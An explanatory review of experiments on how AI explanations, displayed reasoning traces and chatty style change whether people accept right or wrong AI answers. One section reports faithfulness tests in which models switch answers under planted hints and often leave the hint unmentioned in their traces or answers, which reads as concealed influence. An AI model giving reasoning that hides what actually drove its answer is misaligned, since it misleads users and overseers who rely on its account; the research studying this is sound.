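This experiment provides little evidence about over-reliance. The chatbot gave users access to data, with no AI decision to explain or reject, and the experiment measured only whether users intended to rely on the system's information. Chatbot users were no more willing than dashboard users to act on that information alone, but they were more willing to act on it after checking it with another tool.

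| Study | People analysed | Understanding | Trust or attitude | Acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 306 | No better with rule-based chat than with a dashboard; lower feature score with the LLM agent | No significant gain over a dashboard | Higher with every explanation interface |
| Mindlin and colleagues | 107 | Better with clickable questions | No difference in confidence | Not measured |
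| Zhang and colleagues | 60 | Better with the trained chat model | Higher | Not measured |
| Shen and colleagues | 13 | Better with chat, by users' own ratings | Chat rated more useful | Not measured |
| Figliè and colleagues | 134 | Not measured | Equally willing to rely on either alone | Not measured |

The results that favour conversation therefore don't contradict the loan experiment, because most of them concern something else. Mindlin's participants learned to predict the model's output, whether it was right or wrong. A loan officer who has learned that the model refuses nearly everyone without a credit history can predict that it will refuse the applicant with the large loan. To recognise that refusal as a mistake, the officer would also have to know that people who have paid their rent on time for ten years usually repay their loans. A method that only describes the model doesn't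 provide that information.

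## How written reasons change acceptance of right and wrong answers

Written reasons can include facts about the world that those methods leave out, such as how often people with a good rent record repay their loans. Researchers study the effect of such reasons by comparing people who get only an answer with people who also get reasons for it.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of explanations before chat assistants were common, in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021). They used tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, including questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The AI's advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

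### Factual questions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. The participants thought aloud and could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked. Across 48 tasks, ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 and wrong in 13. Participants ended up agreeing with 33 of the right replies and 9 of the wrong ones.

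Everyone then repeated the tasks with a list of suggested prompts, such as one asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 repeats, people gave the same answer as before. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, so the extra questions changed their confidence much more often than their answers. The study let people converse freely, but sixteen people are too few for firm conclusions.

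For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 people online and gave each of them eight questions with two possible answers. An invented assistant called Theta answered half of them correctly. Some replies contained only the answer, while others added a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. The researchers produced the explanations by giving ChatGPT an answer and asking why it was correct, once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. The explanations were therefore arguments for answers ChatGPT had been given, and could not describe how Theta reached them.

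The discrimination row follows from the two rows above it.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Discrimination | −11.0 points | −4.6 points | 5.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Wanted to ask more, answer right | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
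| Wanted to ask more, answer wrong | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

When people saw only an answer, without written reasons, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This is because the researchers had kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers sounded more likely from the start.

Explanations raised acceptance in every comparison. Without sources, they raised it more for right answers (11.0 points) than for wrong ones (4.6 points), as if they helped people tell the two apart. With sources, the pattern reversed, with rises of 6.5 points for right answers and 8.7 for wrong ones. Kim and colleagues report that the effects on right and wrong answers did not differ significantly. Averaged over both comparisons, acceptance rose by about 9 points for right answers and 7 for wrong ones, close to the equal rise expected if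 explanations were purely persuasive.

People also couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones. When they saw an explanation without sources, they rated the justification at 5.52 on a seven-point scale for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. An explanation more than halved the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, equally for right and wrong answers. Participants never saw a reply to their follow-up questions, so the experiment can't show whether asking would have helped. But if reasons satisfy people this easily, many will never question the assistant.

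When Theta gave no explanation, sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = .002). Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more doubtful or careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

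Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Nineteen people wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself. The contradictions were accidental and occurred in three questions, so part of the gap may come from those questions being easier.

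### Wording and length

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more persuasive wording has a larger effect. The 320 participants used a table of facts about a person to predict either whether an adult earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a course. GPT-4o made a prediction for each case and was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw the prediction without an explanation. The others also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

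People relied on the AI most when it gave its reasons in a neutral paragraph, and only that group followed it significantly more often than the group without explanations. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). The extremely persuasive texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off, and people took longer to decide after reading them.

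Marusich and colleagues then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. In the groups with explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. They present this exploratory analysis as a chart without a significance test, so it suggests but doesn't establish that these groups became worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

The lack of a difference in accuracy doesn't rule out such a loss. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and explanations raise acceptance of right predictions by 3 points and of wrong ones by 7. The change in accuracy is

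0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0 points

although discrimination has fallen by 4 points. If acceptance instead rises by 5 points for both, accuracy improves by only 2 points, which an experiment with 80 people per group could easily miss.

The explanations in this experiment were of similar length, so length can't account for the differences between styles. Length does seem to affect confidence, however. Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), found that people who read a model's explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. To show that length also affects reliance, an experiment would have to measure whether people accept more wrong answers when explanations are longer.

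### Medical images

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 623 people without medical training classified photographs as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or as harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images with and without advice from an image classifier, which was right about ten of them and wrong about two. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in August 2026.

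One group saw the classifier's prediction and confidence score. Other groups got a heat map of the regions that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or written reasons. To produce the written reasons, the researchers asked GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, to explain the classifier's prediction. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed compared with their decisions without the AI.

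| | Prediction and confidence | Heat map | Similar images | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| All images | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

There were only two possible answers, so any fall in accuracy when the AI was wrong means an equal rise in acceptance of its wrong answers. Written reasons raised acceptance of right answers by 4.8 points more than the prediction and confidence alone did, and acceptance of wrong answers by 6.5 points more. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers estimated the extra loss of accuracy from wrong advice at 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.3. This is fairly good evidence that written reasons increased the loss, but the size of the increase is uncertain. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*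 (2026) describes the 14.6-point loss as the effect of the AI's answer alone, but that group also saw the classifier's confidence, which may have made some people more careful.

Written reasons had the best overall figure because the AI was right ten times out of twelve, although the overall differences between explanation types were not significant. With written reasons, people accepted right answers 4.8 points more often, and wrong answers 6.5 points more often, than with the prediction and confidence. If people behaved the same way with a worse classifier, written reasons would do worse overall than the prediction and confidence once the classifier's accuracy fell below about 58%.

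In one case, the classifier labelled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma. The written explanation applied doctors' melanoma checklist and noted that the mole's two halves didn't match. Someone looking at the photograph could see the irregular shape but wouldn't know that harmless moles can look like that. The quality of the reasons also seemed to matter little. When the AI was right but dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor, people still did about 12 points better with written reasons than with heat maps. Xu and colleagues add that their prompt may have given the explanations a confident tone.

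They also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, typing in a diagnosis for a skin condition shown in a picture. On their own, the doctors' first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction and confidence raised this by 25.8 points and its written reasons by 17.7, but the difference between the two gains was not significant. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed, and the researchers conclude that expertise protected them from bad advice.

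That conclusion needs better evidence. People who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose, and a doctor who replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis gets the same score as before. The researchers also compared the doctors with 320 medical students and found that more of the students were "deferential", meaning they were never right when the AI was wrong. But knowing less dermatology would also make someone fit that definition, even if they ignored the AI. Counting how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would test the claim directly.

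### Visual puzzles and LSAT questions

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that written reasons worked much better for one kind of problem than another. The first problems were visual puzzles from a dataset called RAVEN. Each is a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the solver has to work out the pattern's rules and pick the missing panel from eight options.

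In the first study, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was a paragraph by Claude 3.7 Sonnet for half of the session and a heat map from a different model for the other half. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after students saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale barely changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

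The students' accuracy when the AI was wrong was 33.67% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%, or from 70 correct answers to 67 in this small sample. The explanations made the students a little surer without visibly changing their answers, so this study shows an effect on an attitude but not on reliance.

In a second study, 100 students in five groups of 20 solved ten puzzles each. People without AI got 24.6% right, and people who saw only the AI's answer got 53.5%. Accuracy was 57.0% with written reasons and 60.5% when people saw the model's probability for each option. Cohen and colleagues also measured recovery, which is how often people rejected a wrong AI answer and then chose the right one. Recovery was 16.2% with written reasons and 37.5% with probabilities, or 13 and 30 of the 80 decisions in each group. Someone who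 rejects the AI's answer still has seven options to choose from, so a low recovery rate can reflect difficult puzzles as well as over-reliance.

The abstract of the paper's first version concluded that written reasons "substantially suppress" recovery, and that showing probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy and recovery than explanations did. But one "group" in the statistical comparison had no participants of its own. It was a rule that accepted the AI's answer when the AI's top two options were more than 10 percentage points apart and otherwise used the person's answer. The researchers calculated its results from the answers of the 20 people who saw probabilities.

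The revised version uses the rule only as a benchmark and drops the claims of significance. The gap in recovery is just short of significance at the usual threshold (p = .055), and neither explanations nor probabilities significantly improved accuracy over the AI's answer alone.

The groups also solved different puzzles. The written reasons came from Claude and the probabilities from an image model, so the researchers picked puzzles separately for each model to give every group six right answers and four wrong ones. If Claude happened to make its mistakes on harder puzzles, recovery would be lower in the written-reasons group regardless of the explanations.

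The LSAT study doesn't have this problem. Eighty students answered ten questions, and ChatGPT-5's answers were again right on six and wrong on four. The expert reasons were those Bansal's group had used, based on a commercial preparation guide.

| | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
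| With expert reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With LLM reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw LLM reasons accepted more of the AI's right answers and recovered from more of its wrong ones, and a purely persuasive explanation can't do both. They gave 145 correct answers out of 200 (72.5%), compared with 97 for people who saw only the AI's answer, and would have scored 60% by always following the AI. The evidence on recovery is weaker. People recovered in 38 of 80 decisions with LLM reasons, compared with 22 when they saw only the answer, and the paper prints the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

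For the LLM reasons, Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT for one or two sentences on each of the four options and how it related to the argument in the question. Participants saw this text unedited, so even when ChatGPT chose wrongly, they could read something about the right option. The improvement may come from seeing all the options discussed, in which case a paragraph arguing for a single answer might not produce it.

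The original paper also argued that ratings such as trust and clarity predict performance poorly. The confidence scores from the first study support this, but the later studies don't. On the puzzles, people rated the probabilities highest for trust, clarity and understanding, and were also most accurate with them. The same was true of LLM reasons on the LSAT questions.

### Checking the reasons against the problem

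*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld) argues that an explanation helps people decide well only if it lets them verify that the answer is right. If an assistant claims that 91 is not prime because 7 × 13 = 91, anyone can check the multiplication. If it predicts that a student will pass because he studies five to ten hours a week and has never failed a class, a reader can confirm both facts and still not know whether he will pass.

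This account fits the results of Marusich and colleagues, whose participants could check the facts in an explanation but not the prediction. It also fits the results for lay people in the skin study, who could see that a mole was irregular but didn't know what that meant. The reasons did help with LSAT questions, which contain everything needed to answer them, so a reader can go back to the argument and check whether an option weakens it.

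The visual puzzles are harder to explain. Written reasons brought no clear gain, even though the puzzles also contain everything needed to solve them, and someone who reads that each row gains one shape can count the shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning words back into spatial patterns takes effort. Some of the reasons may also have been poor, since Claude had trouble counting shapes and the researchers gave it the counts for some of the puzzles. People could have checked the false claim about Brazil with simple arithmetic, yet most accepted it or others like it. Checking therefore has to take little enough effort that people bother to do it, and separate work examines how people weigh that effort against the benefits.

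Adding effort to the account makes it more realistic but harder to test, because whenever explanations fail to help, one can say they were too hard to check. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure beforehand how long each explanation takes to check and how often people check it correctly, and then predict where explanations will help. None of the experiments described here did this.

A reason can be true and still support a wrong answer. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested explanations of AI advice on chest X-rays, where the advice and the explanation could each be right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, correct explanations misled people into agreeing with it. A reader who checks such an explanation finds no error in it, and so has another reason to accept the wrong advice. Verifying the answer also requires checking that it follows from the reasons and that nothing important is missing.

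Experts should be better at this, so the account predicts that reasons will help them more. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) gives some support. In its smaller validation study, dermatologists averaged 84.0% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 86.3% with explanations added, and the combined analysis of both studies found a significant gain. But more experienced dermatologists gained no more than others. A gain in overall accuracy could also come from persuasion alone if the AI was usually right.

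*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports results for right and wrong advice separately. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. Some worked alone, and the others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The standard output was a short diagnosis, often with a few reasons, so it was not a true "answer only" condition. The step-by-step format gave a long argument for one diagnosis, and the list format gave five possible diagnoses with a justification for each. Doctors who got step-by-step reasons were 7.2 points more accurate than those who got the standard output (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2).

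| | Standard output | Step by step | List of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 63 words | 189 words | 209 words |
| First diagnosis right | 75% | 80% | 65% |
| Accepted right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Accepted right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Accepted wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | no such cases | 63.3% |
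| Accepted wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasons help doctors find the AI's errors. Doctors accepted far fewer wrong diagnoses with these reasons than with the list, but about as many as with the standard output. GPT-4 also got one more case right when it worked step by step, which alone could raise doctors' accuracy by up to 5 points. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it was no longer statistically significant when they included only cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

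It is also unclear whether doctors were checking the reasons. If they were, an incorrect explanation should have made them more hesitant, as it seems to have done with the other two formats. But with step-by-step reasons, they accepted right diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was incorrect. These percentages come from different and sometimes very few cases, so they can't establish whether doctors checked the reasons.

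The list did worst even though it resembles the LSAT explanations, which also covered several options. One difference is that an LSAT question always includes the right answer, whereas GPT-4's list left out the correct diagnosis in 4 of the 20 cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete enough to stop doctors from considering other diagnoses.

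## What users take from displayed reasoning

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and some assistants display it. The trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, because it comes first and often includes doubts, corrections and abandoned attempts. Readers may therefore give it more weight than an argument the assistant adds afterwards.

### Traces, summaries and reasons written afterwards

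Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, illustrate what users may see with a problem from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. It asks for the value of

∫ x² cos x ÷ (1 + eˣ) dx, from −π/2 to π/2

DeepSeek-R1, a model that shows users its full trace, chose the right option, π²/4 − 2. Its trace gives a shortcut for integrals of this form, then a check that the shortcut is valid, the worked integration, and a comparison of the result with the four options.

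Palod and colleagues say that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary instead of the raw trace. In their experiment, a different model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the summaries. Its summary of this trace leaves out the check of the shortcut and replaces the integration with the words "after performing the necessary calculations". It also wrongly calls the expression inside the integral symmetric, a claim that isn't in the trace. Someone who sees only the summary can't tell whether a mistake like this came from R1 or GPT-4o-mini.

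Explanations written after the answer are even further removed from how it was produced. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, received the problem and R1's answer and had to explain why the answer was correct. As in Kim's experiment, the result is an argument for an answer supplied in advance.

None of these texts is guaranteed to be faithful. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers, and a trace can lead to a correct answer without mentioning everything that influenced that answer. A summary of the trace has the same gaps and can add errors.

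### A faithfulness test with planted hints

Researchers test whether a trace is faithful by planting a reason themselves, because they can't look up the model's real reasons and compare them with the trace. For example, a model might answer B to a chemistry question with four options, then switch to C when a researcher asks again and adds that a professor thinks the answer is C. The hint is the only change, so it presumably caused the switch. Researchers count the trace as faithful if it names the professor's opinion as an influence, and as unfaithful if it gives only chemical reasons for C. They exclude cases where the answer stays the same.

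Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of attempts. In these cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which used the same kinds of hint, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

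Newer models may have improved, but the scoring method also matters. When Young used three automatic methods to classify the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that present an answer as someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. The rate for these hints was 53.9%, one of the two lowest. Such hints are common in conversation, since users often say what they think the answer is. The test did not include the closed models behind the most popular assistants, whose rates could be higher or lower.

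Someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. A keyword count found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the trace. A keyword can also appear in a trace that mentions the hint only to dismiss it.

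*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In the chemistry example, the professor's opinion might draw the model's attention to C, and the chemical argument in the trace might then actually lead it to that answer. The trace would be incomplete but not false. The paper's experiments used three small models, so they are weak evidence about large ones, but the objection applies to any hint test. A low score shows that traces leave out influences on the answer. Researchers have to change the steps in a trace to find out whether those steps also affect the answer. Young describes earlier work in which researchers cut traces short or inserted mistakes into them, and the effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks.

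### Exam problems most people couldn't solve

A trace's faithfulness may not determine whether it helps people recognise wrong answers. Palod and colleagues tested whether traces help, using five groups of 25 high-school graduates who could follow the exam problems but mostly couldn't solve them. Everyone judged eight of R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgment. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the full trace, a summary of it, reasons for the answer, and reasons for and against it.

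The discrimination row follows from the two rows above it.

| | Answer alone | Full trace | Summary | One-sided reasons | Two-sided reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 60.4% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 54.2% | 54.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 46.9% |
| Discrimination | 6.2 points | 21.0 points | 15.0 points | 16.0 points | 20.8 points |
| False trust | 47.3% | 41.9% | 43.6% | 43.9% | 40.9% |
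| Rated helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer | not asked | 56.5% | 64.0% | 83.0% | 72.4% |

Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures for accuracy and recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were wrong,

wrong answers accepted = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

This gives about 53% for the answer alone, 55% for the trace, 52% for the summary, 58% for one-sided reasons and 47% for two-sided reasons. In both sets of figures, users accepted wrong answers about as often with a trace as without one.

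According to the abstract, traces and reasons written afterwards increase acceptance "regardless of their correctness", and only two-sided reasons improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures for traces don't fit this, because people who saw a trace accepted about 15 points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, as one would expect from an informative explanation. They also told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw two-sided reasons. One-sided reasons come closer to the abstract's description, since they raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by 3.8. This resembles what Kim's group found for explanations without sources.

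The paper also claims that traces significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but false trust was highest with the answer alone. A footnote attributes this result to people knowing too little to tell right answers from wrong ones without more information. If so, the trace gave them some of the information they needed.

No statistical test in the paper compares the trace with the answer alone. The appendix compares each of the other conditions only with two-sided reasons. Of the twelve tests on people's judgments, two were significant. People who saw two-sided reasons judged answers more accurately than people who saw the answer alone (p = .032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw one-sided reasons (p = .017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for twelve tests. In a simpler comparison in the same appendix, accuracy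 was 7.3 points higher with two-sided reasons than with the answer alone, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

The effect of traces is similarly uncertain. Compared with the answer alone, a trace improved discrimination by about 15 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 34 by a rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent. The experiment is therefore too imprecise to show whether traces only persuade users or help them a great deal.

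The two-sided reasons may also have worked differently from how the paper describes. Compared with the trace, they lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same 7 points, so they seem to have made people more reluctant to accept answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In the integral example, the reasons against the answer are mostly generic warnings that apply equally to correct and mistaken solutions, such as that someone might mishandle the substitution. More reluctance may still be useful where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

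It isn't obvious how a trace could help people who can't solve the problem. Perhaps traces for wrong answers look worse, for example because they contain more dead ends. The paper's figures imply that 56% of answers were wrong when people rated the trace unhelpful, and 45% when they rated it helpful. That difference could easily be due to chance. People also rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

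The ratings also show that people are poor judges of where a text comes from. They rated the one-sided reasons most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer and R1's trace least helpful, even though V3 wrote the reasons without access to the trace.

### When the user knows more than the AI

Users sometimes have information that the model lacks, such as a loan officer who knows that an applicant has paid her rent on time for ten years. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on this situation. The 752 participants acted as hiring managers and predicted whether each candidate should be hired, first alone and then after seeing the AI's recommendation. They earned $0.075 for each correct decision.

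The right decision came from a formula that gave education a weight of 1, experience 1.2 and personality fit 1.5. A candidate who scores 4 for education, 4 for experience and 1 for fit gets 10.3, while one with 3, 3 and 5 gets 14.1. Without the fit score, the first candidate leads by 8.8 to 6.6. For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the AI could see the fit score. For the next 20, only the participants could see it, and the researchers told them so.

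A third of the participants saw no reasoning. The rest saw either a brief or an extensive version, both based on the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The extensive version followed three lines of reasoning to the recommendation, and the brief one stopped after the first.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, nobody sees fit | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement, only the participant sees fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
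| Gain in accuracy from seeing fit | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

People agreed less with the AI once they had information it lacked, but those who saw its reasoning still agreed with it about 4 percentage points more often than those who didn't (p < .001). Over 20 candidates, that is a little less than one extra agreement per person. The new information also improved accuracy significantly less for people who saw the reasoning. The length of the reasoning had no detectable effect on agreement, although the researchers had expected longer arguments to persuade more.

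Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. The smaller gain in the groups shown reasoning is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because they measured each group's gain from its own accuracy in the first half. Reasoning had modestly raised accuracy in that half, as one would expect when the AI was better than people at the task. The groups shown reasoning therefore started from a higher level, and their smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean they made worse decisions at the end.

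The extra agreement is harder to explain away, because the AI's reasoning could discuss only education and experience, and nothing in it should have made people more willing to ignore a low fit score. But some of it may have come from learning. After reading the reasoning for 20 candidates, people may have started to weigh education and experience as the AI did, and so reached the same decision before they saw its advice.

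Participants couldn't tell the AI about the fit score and ask it to reconsider. Chen and colleagues suggest testing such exchanges, but note that users would first have to realise they have information the AI lacks. A reply that took the fit score into account could remove the problem, but one that explained the score away, as in the rare disease example, could make the problem worse.

### Flaws planted in the reasoning

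People can use a trace to find errors only if they notice the flaws in it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one example each of a model's reasoning about a picture and a short description of a social situation. Each example ended with a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some examples intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inserting a detail that wasn't in the picture or description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

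| | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact reasoning | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About two thirds of people noticed a contradiction or an invented detail, but most didn't notice when a step was missing. Some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state. This weakness is still worrying, because missing steps were also the most common error GPT-5.2 found when Park and colleagues had it check the unaltered reasoning of six models.

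People who reported an error in flawed reasoning gave an average trust rating of 1.99 out of 7. Those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for intact reasoning, though neither rating is high. The comparison can't establish cause. Missing the error may have preserved people's trust, or people who liked the verdict may have read the reasoning less critically. Park and colleagues say their findings don't show that agreement reduces attention. The ratings also measure attitudes towards moral verdicts that nobody had to act on. Participants may have read more carefully than ordinary users do, because they first had to say whether there was an error.

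The researchers also varied the tone. People reported errors 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident, while agreement and trust hardly changed. The paper describes this as confident wording suppressing scrutiny, but confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections. All three figures are below the average detection rate of about 58% for the three types of flawed reasoning, so they seem to include the intact reasoning, where reporting an error is a false alarm.

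### What readers can check

The first obstacle for users is the length of the displayed reasoning. *ReTrace*, a system by Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), groups the steps of a trace into phases, summarises each phase and lets users open the original text. For one test question, about how many years had passed between two events in a paragraph on a medieval war, 88% of the steps in R1's trace belonged to the phase in which the model refines and re-checks its answer.

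Eighteen people used two versions of *ReTrace* and a plain-text trace. With *ReTrace*, they wrote somewhat better summaries of the model's strategy, with a median score of 1.5 out of 2 compared with 1.0 for plain text, and generally found the work easier. Their judgments of whether the answer was right didn't improve, because the questions were easy enough to check without help. They were correct 17 times out of 18 with plain text, and 16 and 17 times with the two versions. The study therefore shows that people can understand a trace better, but not that this helps them catch mistakes.

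One participant said that confidence "comes from understanding how it got this result". That is a good reason for confidence only if the displayed reasoning matches what happens inside the model, and Felder and colleagues do not claim that it does.

A tidier layout may even make errors harder to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people compare six formats for GPT-5's reasoning. People preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step text was better for finding planted errors. The preferred formats also led people to flag correct reasoning as wrong more often, and to have high trust but little willingness to check. The formats weren't tested equally, because Lim and colleagues could plant errors in only two of the six for factual questions, so they also report results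 separately for each type of question.

In the rare disease example, suppose the assistant had written in its trace only that the test is right 99% of the time and that the patient therefore almost certainly has the disease. A reader who knows that rarity matters could notice that the one-in-a-thousand figure is missing and reject the argument, but people in Park's experiment usually failed to notice missing steps like this one. If the assistant had calculated a 9% chance in the trace and still answered "almost certainly", far more readers would probably have spotted the conflict.

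The reader still couldn't tell whether the model got the answer wrong because it left out the figure. The patient might have mentioned feeling sure they were ill, and the model might have produced a calculation to match that opinion. The cause makes no difference to the patient, since the argument fails either way. But if the remark caused the mistake, teaching the model about rare diseases won't prevent it. To find out, an engineer would have to ask the question again without the remark and see whether the answer changes.

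## How conversational style and the effort of checking affect trust

In the rare disease example, the assistant called the user's objection a good question and then answered it wrongly. The compliment contains no information about medical tests, but it may have made the answer easier to accept. Conversational style and the effort of checking the reasons can both affect whether a user accepts an answer, whatever those reasons are.

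### A health chatbot that made false claims

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) tested whether a conversational style makes people more likely to believe false information. Their 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose a sample question, got a false answer and rated how credible it was. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

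Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you* describes a study in which some participants used an assistant that remembered details, made small talk and typed its replies out gradually, while others used one that gave instant, impersonal replies. Participants found false information more credible when it came from the conversational version.

Liao and Sundar attribute this to the "negative machine heuristic", the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. In their account, people are wary of what a machine tells them when this assumption comes to mind, and a chatty reply keeps that from happening.

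It isn't obvious why such a belief would protect anyone from a false claim about cancer. Someone who sees the assistant as a cold machine might trust it more on matters of fact. Penn State's account of the study, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), mentions a common assumption that AI is always more objective and accurate than people. In an earlier conference abstract with the same design and number of participants, Liao and Sundar also gave a different explanation, that conversation strengthens a "social presence heuristic", presumably the sense of dealing with someone rather than something. Both could be at work, but the evidence for the effect is firmer than for either explanation.

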